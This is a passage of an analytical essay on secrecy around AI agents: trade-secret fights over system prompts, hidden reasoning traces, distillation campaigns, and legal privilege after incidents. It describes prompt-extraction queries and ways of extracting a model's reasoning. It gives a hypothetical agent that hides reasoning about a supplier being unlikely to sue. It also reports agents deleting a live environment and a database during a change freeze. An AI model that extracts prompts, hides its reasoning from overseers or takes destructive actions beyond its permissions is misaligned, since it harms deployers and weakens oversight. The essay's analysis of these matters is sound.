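That suit involved similar tactics, including a query, quoted by Steptoe, that asked whether the antibiotic bacitracin was a beta lactam and then asked for the prompt. The defendants argued that the prompt couldn't be secret if any member of the public could ask for it, and OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade-secret claim. Its breach-of-contract claims survived a later motion to dismiss, but Hughes (2026) reported in October, in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, that the companies had settled. OpenEvidence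 had also settled a suit against Veracity Health that didn't include a trade-secret claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). After three lawsuits, no court had decided whether a system prompt can be a trade secret.

xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI, which a federal judge dismissed for the second time in June 2026, was about former employees and source code, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains. *Trinidad v. OpenAI* is more relevant to a company that uses someone else's model. Rebecca Trinidad, representing herself, claimed that OpenAI took methods she had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. The court dismissed her federal trade-secret claim for good in January 2026. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection*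 (2026) calls this the first decision to directly address whether sharing a secret with an AI platform forfeits protection. The café chain, which sends its system prompt to a developer, would be in a better position if its contract bound the developer to confidentiality.

The Massachusetts chapter of Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says courts could treat prompt extraction either as improper or as something like reverse engineering. If courts allowed extraction, companies might make their models harder to trick into revealing prompts. The chapter notes that this would also strengthen their claim that the prompt deserves protection, so a company can improve its legal position by hiding more.

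Even a win for OpenEvidence would have settled only whether a competitor may extract a prompt, leaving open whether a patient whose doctor had relied on a bad answer could obtain the same prompt as evidence in court.

### What it costs to contest a refusal

Suppose the bakery writes again, and the café chain replies that its supplier-evaluation process is proprietary and confidential. The reply takes almost no effort, and the chain doesn't have to say which record is secret or why. If it sued a competitor over the same information, it would eventually have to identify the secret with reasonable precision, though this can take a while. Thompson Hine's *Trade Secret Quarterly* (2026) describes an appeals ruling that judges should usually wait until summary judgment or trial to decide whether a plaintiff has done so.

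To test the chain's claim, the bakery would have to sue, probably for breach of contract. It would then request the records in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, and ask the judge to overrule the chain's objection. It might have to take similar steps to get records from the developer and the agent platform.

In an invented example, the bakery has lost $40,000 in profit. Suing would take sixty hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour and forty hours of an expert's time at $350 an hour, a total of $38,000. If the bakery has a 50% chance of getting the records, and a 60% chance of winning once it has them, it would recover 0.5 × 0.6 × $40,000 = $12,000 on average. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, so the bakery would lose an average of $26,000 by suing. A sensible bakery would therefore drop the claim, and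 no judge would consider whether two words in a supplier file are a trade secret.

Under the European recitals, courts should be able to act against companies that bring abusive trade-secret claims, for instance to intimidate a competitor. Such powers don't help against a company that has merely declined to answer a letter.

Graves and Katyal argue in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (2021) that companies have learned to take advantage of trade-secret law. In a passage quoted by Cofone and Strandburg, they write that labelling "sensitive or embarrassing information" as a trade secret can stall or silence calls for disclosure. Trade-secret law developed largely around disputes with competitors and former employees, but Graves and Katyal describe companies using it to keep information from regulators, journalists and the public, including statistics on workforce diversity. Those statistics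 may make a company look bad, but they would hardly help a competitor build a better product.

They would keep trade secrecy but have courts examine the effects of disclosure more closely. Where the public interest is strong and the case for competitive harm is weak, they think a company shouldn't win just because its claim barely meets the definition of a trade secret. Their examples show that companies apply the label too broadly, but not how often. The approach would work well for the bakery's note, but only if the dispute reached a judge.

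### Secret scores in court

Courts dealt with secret software long before AI purchasing agents existed. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, which made the program, refused to reveal how COMPAS weighed different factors because it considered this a trade secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how the program had calculated it.

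He lost. The court reasoned that he could check his answers and the criminal record that went into his scores, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. Wisconsin judges could keep using COMPAS as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence, but reports containing the scores had to carry written warnings, including one that Northpointe had kept its method secret. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court didn't understand the program. The lawyers could answer few questions about it, and her colleagues had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

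Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates how much a teacher has improved students' test scores. Teachers could lose their jobs over a bad rating. SAS kept the equations and source code secret even from the district, which didn't check the scores itself. The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let its main claim go forward. The union argued that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores and so were denied due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires of governments. The judge rejected the union's other constitutional claims.

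The judge saw no need to make SAS disclose its trade secrets publicly. If a public agency's use of a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, he wrote, the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The district settled later that year, before trial. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

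The bakery can't rely directly on the Houston ruling, because a café chain doesn't owe its suppliers constitutional due process. It also knows less than Loomis did, because he could read the information that went into his score and the bakery hasn't seen the note. But the Houston remedy could be useful to lawmakers, since it protects the software company's secret while stopping its customer from using that secret against people who can't check the result.

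But seeing the inputs may not be enough. Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) discusses Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was up for parole and had a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in the answers on his form but couldn't show how much it had affected the score, because the weights were secret. Similarly, if the bakery got only the note, it could prove that the note was wrong but not that the agent would otherwise have kept the contract.

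Wexler mainly criticises the trade-secret privilege, a rule in many US states that can let a company withhold a secret from a court unless this would conceal fraud or cause injustice. In 2015 a California appeals court applied it in a murder case against Martell Chubbs. The prosecution had evidence from TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA, and the court allowed the program's maker to keep the source code from the defence. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal also criticises courts for too often denying defendants the code behind the evidence used to convict them.

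Wexler argues that criminal courts shouldn't recognise a trade secret privilege. Defendants already have to show that the evidence they want is relevant, so they can't demand a company's code out of curiosity. In civil lawsuits, judges regularly make companies show trade secrets to their direct competitors under protective orders. A court that recognises the privilege therefore treats someone facing prison as a greater threat to a company's business than its competitors. Wexler also expects the privilege to encourage companies to claim secrecy too often.

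Civil courts accept the risk that a protective order will fail and a trade secret will leak, even though the leak can't be undone and the dispute is only about money. Wexler's conclusion doesn't fully apply to the bakery, because it depends partly on what a criminal defendant stands to lose. But her comparison with civil lawsuits does, since the bakery would be asking for something that civil courts already order.

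### The case for secrecy, and a reply

Suppose three people spend a year building a purchasing agent for cafés on a large developer's model. Nearly everything they have made themselves is in the prompt, the memory design and the scaffolding. If a bigger company could read all that, it might be selling a copy within weeks, and the three would have trouble raising money for their next idea. The European recitals give much the same justification, stating that copying lets others free-ride on a company's work and that small firms rely on trade secrets even more than large ones do. They also argue that legal protection helps companies share knowledge with partners.

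Patents are often a poor substitute for trade secrecy because an inventor has to publish how the invention works. Steptoe also notes that US courts treat applying ordinary machine-learning steps to a new field as an abstract idea, which can't be patented. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies are turning to trade-secret lawsuits partly because the protection available for AI is limited.

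Secrecy can also prevent cheating. Honest suppliers don't need to know that the café chain's agent pays any bill under $500 without asking a manager, and a dishonest supplier who learned this could split a $2,000 bill into five $400 bills.

Trade secrecy doesn't always help small firms, because a stronger company can use a trade-secret lawsuit against a weaker one. Pathway Medical, which described itself as the less-funded rival, said OpenEvidence was demanding complete access to Pathway's source code and internal communications, as well as the destruction of its products.

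The larger weakness is that these arguments are about competitors and cheats. They are good reasons not to put a system prompt on a public website, but much weaker reasons not to show it to a judge, an expert or the person who was harmed. A company doesn't lose a trade secret by sharing it with someone who has to keep it confidential, such as an employee. The European directive requires safeguards for secrets in trade-secret lawsuits, because owners were reluctant to sue if it meant exposing them. Such safeguards should usually also be enough when someone else needs the same record to prove a case against the company.

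There are exceptions, for example if the bakery also supplies a competing chain. An expert who reads the scaffolding code may be advising another software company a few months later, and can't forget what was in it. For code, it might be better to have an independent expert answer a narrow question, such as whether the software required approval and whether it waited, and report only the answer. Even that could be expensive for a company of three people.

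## Competition and the hiding of reasoning traces

The raw chain of thought is some of the best evidence of why an agent made a mistake, but competitors can also use it to build better models. Anthropic used to show it to customers. By late 2026, customers using Anthropic's models or OpenAI's hosted models got a summary, encrypted text or nothing.

### What a competitor learns from a trace

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several large developers, published *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief about companies that distil someone else's model without permission, often in breach of its terms of use.

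If the teacher model's replies contain only answers, the student model has to infer how to reach them. If the teacher is asked 1,000 times whether to keep a supplier, its yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits of information, and a bad rule, such as keeping every supplier with a short file, might fit most of them. If each answer comes with 300 words of reasoning, the student gets 300,000 words of worked examples of checking delivery dates, separating late payments from late deliveries and identifying out-of-date files. The student is trained to predict every word, so it learns the steps as well as the verdict.

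Training on answers alone can damage a model's reasoning. In *Preserving the trace*, Li and Debnath (2026) trained reasoning models from three families on business data that recorded outcomes without the reasoning behind them, and the models began answering without reasoning first.

Developers usually hide their models' full reasoning, so competitors try to extract it. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to do this: asking the model to write out its reasoning on hard problems, asking it to correct a draft of someone else's reasoning, and asking it to grade an answer and explain the grade in detail. All three also have innocent uses, which makes distillation hard to detect.

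Hiding the trace doesn't protect it completely. A competitor can train a separate model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from what the teacher reveals, and students trained on these reconstructions do better than students trained on answers and summaries. A developer could instead release traces after altering the few sentences that most affect the answer. This makes the traces less useful for training, but it would also make them worse evidence for the bakery than having no trace at all.

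### From o1 to encrypted reasoning

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the decision to "multiple factors including user experience, competitive advantage," and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

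In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which showed its full reasoning. The following month, OpenAI gave users a more detailed view of its o3-mini model's reasoning, though still not the raw text, according to the news report *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025). The summaries OpenAI had shown before were sometimes wrong.

Anthropic started out more open. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also from early 2025, returned the full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). The Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, customers got the summary only if they asked for it. Google made a similar change in May 2025, when it stopped showing developers Gemini's raw reasoning and gave them summaries instead.

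| Model | What a deployer gets by default | What it can get on request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | No readable reasoning; opaque items, encrypted if OpenAI stores nothing | Summary, on models that support it |
| Recent Claude models | Empty text field and encrypted full reasoning | Summary; on some models, only short progress updates |
| Claude 4 models up to Opus 4.6 | Summary and encrypted full reasoning | No raw text |
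| Google's Gemini models, as of late 2025 | No readable reasoning | Summary |
| Open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss | Raw text, if the deployer runs the model itself | Already has it |

People who use an agent built on a hosted model see only what the deployer receives and chooses to show them. Progress updates are notes for the person watching the agent. In June the café manager might have seen "Found three unreliable suppliers. Ending their contracts," and could then have asked why.

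Asking the agent for its reasoning might not have helped. Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse a request to reveal their internal reasoning in an answer, and has a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction". A manager investigating a cancelled contract could send much the same request as someone trying to copy the model.

### The accusations of September 2026

The NSA, CISA and the FBI have since described distillation as a threat to American technological leadership. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and made development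 faster and cheaper.

Reasoning was one of the main targets. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

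A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but, as SecureWorld notes, presented no direct evidence that it had directed them. Some of their dates are also puzzling, since they placed DeepSeek's distillation between late 2024 and mid-2025 but listed GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models it had copied. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last.

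Even so, the concern is more than an excuse for secrecy. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, and Google had seen similar attempts on Gemini. Anthropic stands to gain from this argument, but its numbers are specific and the method is known to work.

The agencies recommended that developers subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, a defence that could itself make agents harder to investigate. The changes SecureWorld lists include giving less reasoning and giving a different but still correct line of reasoning. Developers would tell legitimate researchers, but not the suspects, about the changes. The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know.

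Suppose the developer wrongly flags the café chain's account because the chain sends thousands of similar questions about suppliers. The chain's agent then reasons less carefully, misreads a note and cancels the bakery's contract. The chain could search all its records without finding the cause, because only the developer knows about the flag. Nothing in the advisory suggests that this has happened. But if developers adopt the defence, an investigator should ask whether the developer was restricting the account on the day of the harm.

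### A deployer that can't read its own records

A deployer may not realise that it can't read its agent's reasoning until it tries to. McCanna, who uses Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, looked for its reasoning in the session logs on his own computer and found a 600-character signature but no text. He said this was worth knowing "before you promise anyone an audit trail". He also reported that customers needed an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning. A café chain might be able to negotiate one, but it would have to think of this before anything went wrong.

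The encrypted copy may still be worth keeping. Anthropic's servers can decrypt it, so if the café chain saves it, Anthropic should be able to recover the reasoning for an investigator even after deleting its own copy of the run. This would work only if Anthropic still has the key. A contract could require the developer to recover the reasoning after a serious incident, and the bakery's lawyer should ask the chain to save the encrypted text.

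Developers' defences against copying also make it harder to rerun an incident. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning from a conversation if the customer moves the conversation to another organisation's account or to a less capable model, and describes this as a safeguard against distillation. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also removes reasoning if the customer has edited what came before it. Anthropic has told customers that, on several recent Claude models, such an edit produces an error unless the customer agrees to drop the affected reasoning. Encrypted reasoning from some of these models works only in the account that produced it or a linked account.

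Even with a complete copy of the chain's files, an expert hired by the bakery therefore couldn't resume the agent's work from another account with its earlier reasoning intact. The expert could start again from the beginning, which may be good enough for a short task. If the agent had been working for hours, though, the new run might soon differ from the original. The chain could solve part of the problem by giving the expert supervised access to its account.

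The missing text is a case of commercial opacity because the developer could decrypt it for an expert. Even after reading it, the expert might not learn why the agent cancelled the contract.

### The safety reason for hiding traces

OpenAI's other main reason for hiding o1's reasoning was safety. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. For this to work, OpenAI argued, the model must be free to write its thoughts "in unaltered form", so the company couldn't train the reasoning to comply with its policies or please users. It also didn't want users to see reasoning it hadn't trained in this way.

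If every customer could read the raw text, developers might train models to leave out reasoning that customers object to. For example, a purchasing agent might write that a supplier is small and unlikely to sue, so cancelling its contract is low-risk. A customer complains, and the developer trains the model to stop writing such things. The model might stop considering whether suppliers will sue, or it might keep considering it and leave it out of the text. The trace looks better either way, but in the second case the developer loses a warning and the supplier loses evidence.

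This is a good argument against showing raw traces to everyone. It is weaker against showing one trace to an expert or a court after an incident, because a few confidential readers put much less pressure on a company to tidy up its model's reasoning. The company might still feel some pressure if it expects to lose lawsuits because of embarrassing traces. A rule against training models to make their reasoning more presentable would address that pressure more directly than hiding the traces does, though outsiders would struggle to check whether a company was following it.

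A developer that relies on chains of thought to catch its model misbehaving can hardly tell the bakery that they are useless as evidence. It could fairly say that they are imperfect evidence, and an expert could take that into account.

### Traces and prompts that anyone can read

Open-weight models are the clearest exception to the secrecy. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where they can record everything it writes. OpenAI offers one called gpt-oss. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer confused by the documentation's mention of raw reasoning text concluded that it was there for gpt-oss. So OpenAI provides raw reasoning for a model anyone can download but hides it for the models it sells access to. This fits the competitive explanation, since hiding gpt-oss's reasoning would protect very little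 when competitors can run the model themselves.

If the café chain ran an open-weight model, it could save each raw chain of thought and keep the exact version of the model. An expert could then rerun the June cancellation years later without a developer's permission. But the café chain would have to set up logging, and it could still refuse to show the logs to the bakery.

Some developers also publish their system prompts. Anthropic has published those for its own Claude apps since August 2024, but they wouldn't include the instructions that a café chain writes for its purchasing agent.

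xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the chatbot's unprompted remarks about South Africa in May 2025. It blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the usual review. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the website GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring. It didn't name the person responsible or quote the offending instruction in its statement.

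The published prompts proved useful in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages. People could see on GitHub that xAI then deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But xAI traced the fault to an update to the code that supplied Grok's instructions. The update had made Grok too responsive to other users' posts, and someone with only the published prompt would have missed this part of the cause. A published prompt is most useful when the company also publishes a dated history of changes and discloses any instructions its software adds.

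Publishing prompts seems to have done Anthropic and xAI little harm, which suggests that not every prompt is a valuable secret. But a general chatbot's prompt may matter less to competitors than the prompt a small company uses for purchasing.

### How open developers are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI*, 2026), then fell to 40 in 2025.

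Part of the fall comes from a harder test and a different group of companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several others stricter and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, but without them the average would still have been only about 45. xAI got this score in the same year that it began publishing Grok's prompts, so a company can publish one kind of record and still disclose little else.

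IBM scored 95. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. The gap between 14 and 95 shows that competition doesn't force every developer to be secretive, but companies in the same industry can have different incentives. IBM sells mostly to large organisations, which often want documentation before they buy, while a company that sells image generation to the public may get few such requests.

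The index is mainly about models, and a company could get a perfect score without showing anyone the trace from a particular incident. The researchers did find major gaps in what companies disclose about their models' effects after release, a category that would include records of harm.

The *2025 AI Agent Index* is more relevant to the bakery's problem because it covers products that take actions. Staufer and colleagues filled in the same fields for each of its 30 agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers. Of the 240 safety-related fields, 135 (56%) had no public information. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no testing by outsiders for 23. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself. A report on the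 underlying model isn't a good substitute, since it won't cover the memory or permissions that a deployer adds.

An empty field doesn't prove that a company did no testing, because it may have kept the results private or given them only to customers. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* puts the response rate at 23%, with substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The figures also don't show why companies stayed silent. Test results that showed only an agent's error rate would help competitors much less than raw reasoning would, so protection from distillation poorly explains most of these gaps.

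### Which buyers reward openness

Competition sometimes rewards openness. R1's readable reasoning helped people notice when the model was going wrong, and OpenAI showed more of its own model's reasoning soon afterwards. Programmers want traces to help them fix mistakes, and a bank or hospital may want them because it has to explain its decisions. An office worker who uses an agent to book meetings probably won't pay extra for traces.

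A developer can often satisfy these buyers without revealing much to competitors. In an invented example, releasing every raw trace would attract 100 new business customers worth $20,000 a year each, or $2 million, but would help competitors enough to cost the developer $10 million in sales, a net loss. Releasing traces only after serious incidents, to an expert bound to secrecy, might attract 60 of those customers, or $1.2 million, and barely help competitors, so it could be profitable. Few customers may think to ask for this policy, though, because most people don't consider a possible lawsuit when choosing an agent.

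The bakery isn't the developer's customer, so it can't reward openness by switching to a more open developer. The café chain can, but giving the chain better traces doesn't make it share them. The chain might even prefer an agent whose reasoning it can't read, because it could then truthfully say it has no explanation. It would be more likely to pay for readable traces if it expected to have to explain a cancelled contract to someone it couldn't ignore.

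## How fear of liability shapes what is said, kept and settled

Suppose the bakery's lawyer writes to the café chain and mentions a possible lawsuit. Until then, the purchasing manager could have looked up the note and told the bakery about it. Now the chain's lawyers will probably take over, because anything the manager writes could become evidence.

### Lawyers take charge

Legal privilege lets a company withhold its communications with its lawyers and the work it prepares for litigation. In the United States it can also cover an outside expert the lawyers hire to help them give advice. Clients who expect the other side to read everything won't tell their lawyers the truth, and then the lawyers can't advise them properly. The same rule protects the bakery if it admits to its own lawyer that it once sent an invoice to the wrong address.

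Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts or the records a company would have made anyway. The note and the log of tool calls existed before anyone called a lawyer, so the chain can't make them privileged by sending them to one. But if the lawyers hire an expert to correct the note and rerun the agent 100 times, the results may well be privileged. The bakery could then get the log without learning that the agent had kept the bakery's contract in 94 of the 100 runs. A judge can order a company to hand over some such work if the other side badly needs it and can't reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. That might apply if the developer had since retired the model.

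US courts have been narrowing the legal privilege that protects technical investigations. In *Privilege Under Pressure*, the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2025) summarises an article in which two lawyers trace this change through data-breach cases from 2020 to 2023, including one against the bank Capital One. The lawyers advise companies to assume that privilege won't cover their communications with a forensic firm hired to investigate how an attacker got in.

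Companies have had more success claiming privilege in court when they ran two inquiries. An article in The Circuit Rider, a journal for lawyers, describes using one consultant to help the company fix the problem and a second who works only with its lawyers. In the three cases it cites where courts upheld privilege, the lawyers' consultant didn't share its work with the company's response team. A large developer can afford two inquiries, but a café chain might pay for only one, and its lawyers would have a reason to keep the findings from the staff who run the agent.

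### The report nobody writes

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how these rules affect investigations in practice. It draws on 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022, with people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. The researchers later sent participants a summary of the findings to check.

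None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Before a court made Capital One hand over its report in 2020, one lawyer's clients received written reports about three-quarters of the time. Afterwards, they received them a quarter of the time or less. Another lawyer explained that opponents will fight hard to get a report, so it is much easier to tell them there isn't one.

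When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it heavily. One lawyer banned adjectives and adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports, because a company that followed only three of nine and then had another breach would look negligent. Some lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good or nobody had been affected, so companies had the poorest records of the incidents they most needed to learn from.

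Relying on spoken advice also caused problems for the companies. Investigators said that technical staff struggled to get money for repairs without a document to show their managers, and that lawyers made mistakes when they passed on technical advice. Many of the lawyers, however, thought spoken advice was good enough.

Interviews can't show how common a practice is, and the researchers found many participants through law firms that insurers recommend, where the habit of avoiding reports was strongest. Some of the lawyers also pointed out that forensic firms may like written recommendations because they help sell further work. But the lawyers were describing their own practice and had little reason to exaggerate how often they avoided making records.

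There is less evidence of the same practice after AI incidents, partly because outsiders have nothing to find when a company doesn't write a report. But some AI incidents are also data breaches. A company whose agent emails a customer's file to a stranger will probably get the same advice from the same lawyers.

The harmed person has one advantage with agents, because ordinary logging creates much of the evidence before any lawyer arrives. A lawyer can tell an expert not to write down that the shortened note was decisive, but the note itself should still exist. Lawyers may have more influence over tests a company runs before anything goes wrong. Some of those interviewed toned down security assessments, and one told the investigators to leave a particularly bad one in draft. A developer's lawyers could do the same to a report of a test showing that an agent misreads its notes.

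Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping the materials of an investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, and in return requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. The café chain's engineers could then write frankly to one another about the agent, and the bakery would get the note, the log and perhaps the results of the reruns. This would be good for the bakery, which needs the evidence more than the engineers' opinions. Someone would still have to decide which materials count as evidence and which as frank discussion.

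### What Cruise left out

A company can also fail to mention an important fact while handing over the record that shows it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

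A 45-second video showed this, so nobody had to interpret a neural network. The engineering firm Exponent also worked out why the car had moved. The car's software had classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise published this explanation in a blog post, along with Exponent's report, from which it had removed confidential business information.

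Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, including what happened after the impact.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 October, 12:53 a.m. | Cruise issues a press statement blaming the human driver, apparently before its authors know about the dragging |
| 3:45 a.m. | An employee writes in an internal channel with 77 members that the car drove on after stopping |
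| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise plays the video to NHTSA over a bad connection, and nobody mentions the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its one-day report, which omits the dragging |
| 11 October | Cruise files its ten-day report, which also omits the dragging |
| 3 November | Cruise files an updated report that describes the dragging |

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials. They had planned to play the video and answer questions about it, but connection problems in three of the meetings probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. A paralegal prepared the ten-day report, and nobody told the paralegal to include the dragging.

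Some of the internal messages began with "ACP", presumably for attorney-client privilege. The chief operating officer used it when telling other senior leaders that the car had moved after the crash. In another message with the label, sent after the meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the writer observed that no regulator had "really clued in" to the movement. A label doesn't make a message privileged, but it can give a company grounds to contest its disclosure. These messages became public because Cruise released a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it had hired to investigate.

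Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to mislead officials in the meetings. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting early news reports that Cruise's car had caused the crash. On this account, Cruise worried about bad publicity at least as much as lawsuits. But Cruise was Quinn Emanuel's client. In November 2024, Cruise also accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The charge and Quinn Emanuel's finding don't quite contradict each other, because the charge was about the written report and the finding was mainly about the meetings.

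Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000 and, under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which had accused it of providing incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this payment was the legal maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information.

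These penalties come to about $2.1 million. A source told Fortune (2024) that Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian was worth between $8 million and $12 million, so a company weighing only fines and damages might still have kept quiet. Cruise's loss of its permits, which California suspended three weeks after the crash, partly because of the omission, was a much bigger penalty. Cruise then stopped driving nationwide, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

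Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for showing them some documents under a limited waiver of privilege. US courts disagree about whether a company that shows privileged documents to the government must also show them to people who sue it. A regulator may therefore see an explanation that the injured person can't.

### "User error"

When several things contributed to an incident, a company can choose which one to call the cause. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025 by deleting and recreating the environment it was working in. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the interruption had affected a single service in one region of China, and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

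Both accounts may be right. In Ezell and colleagues' framework, excessive permissions are a contextual cause and choosing to delete the environment is an error of decision. The interruption may have required both. "User error" is also an odd description, because the user was an Amazon engineer using the company's own agent on its own service.

An outsider could check Amazon's explanation only with the engineer's request, the permissions in force, the agent's tool calls and any request for approval. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Amazon's public reply didn't include these records. Amazon said it had since introduced safeguards such as mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which would make sense whether the problem was the permissions or an agent that makes bad decisions.

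A company can't so easily blame users who have their own records. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin posted screenshots showing that Replit's agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin had a record of the conversation because he was the user, while the bakery has only an email.

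If the bakery complained to everyone involved, the developer could blame the café chain for asking the agent to drop "unreliable" suppliers without defining the word. The chain could blame the developer's model for misreading a note. Each might sincerely believe its own account, and could argue it in a letter without producing the note.

### The data Tesla couldn't find

Companies routinely delete most records to save money and protect privacy. Once an American company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to keep the relevant records. If it loses electronic ones, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. This intent requirement protects companies that make honest mistakes, but it also leaves the harmed person to prove what the company intended when most of the evidence is inside the company.

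*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how hard this can be even when the missing data are readable. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

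The car had compiled a "snapshot" of its data, from which Tesla could make a video of what the car had detected. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family began asking for crash data and the video in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers under two identifiers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the snapshot, along with evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida wrote in its *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) that Tesla had the data on its servers "all along".

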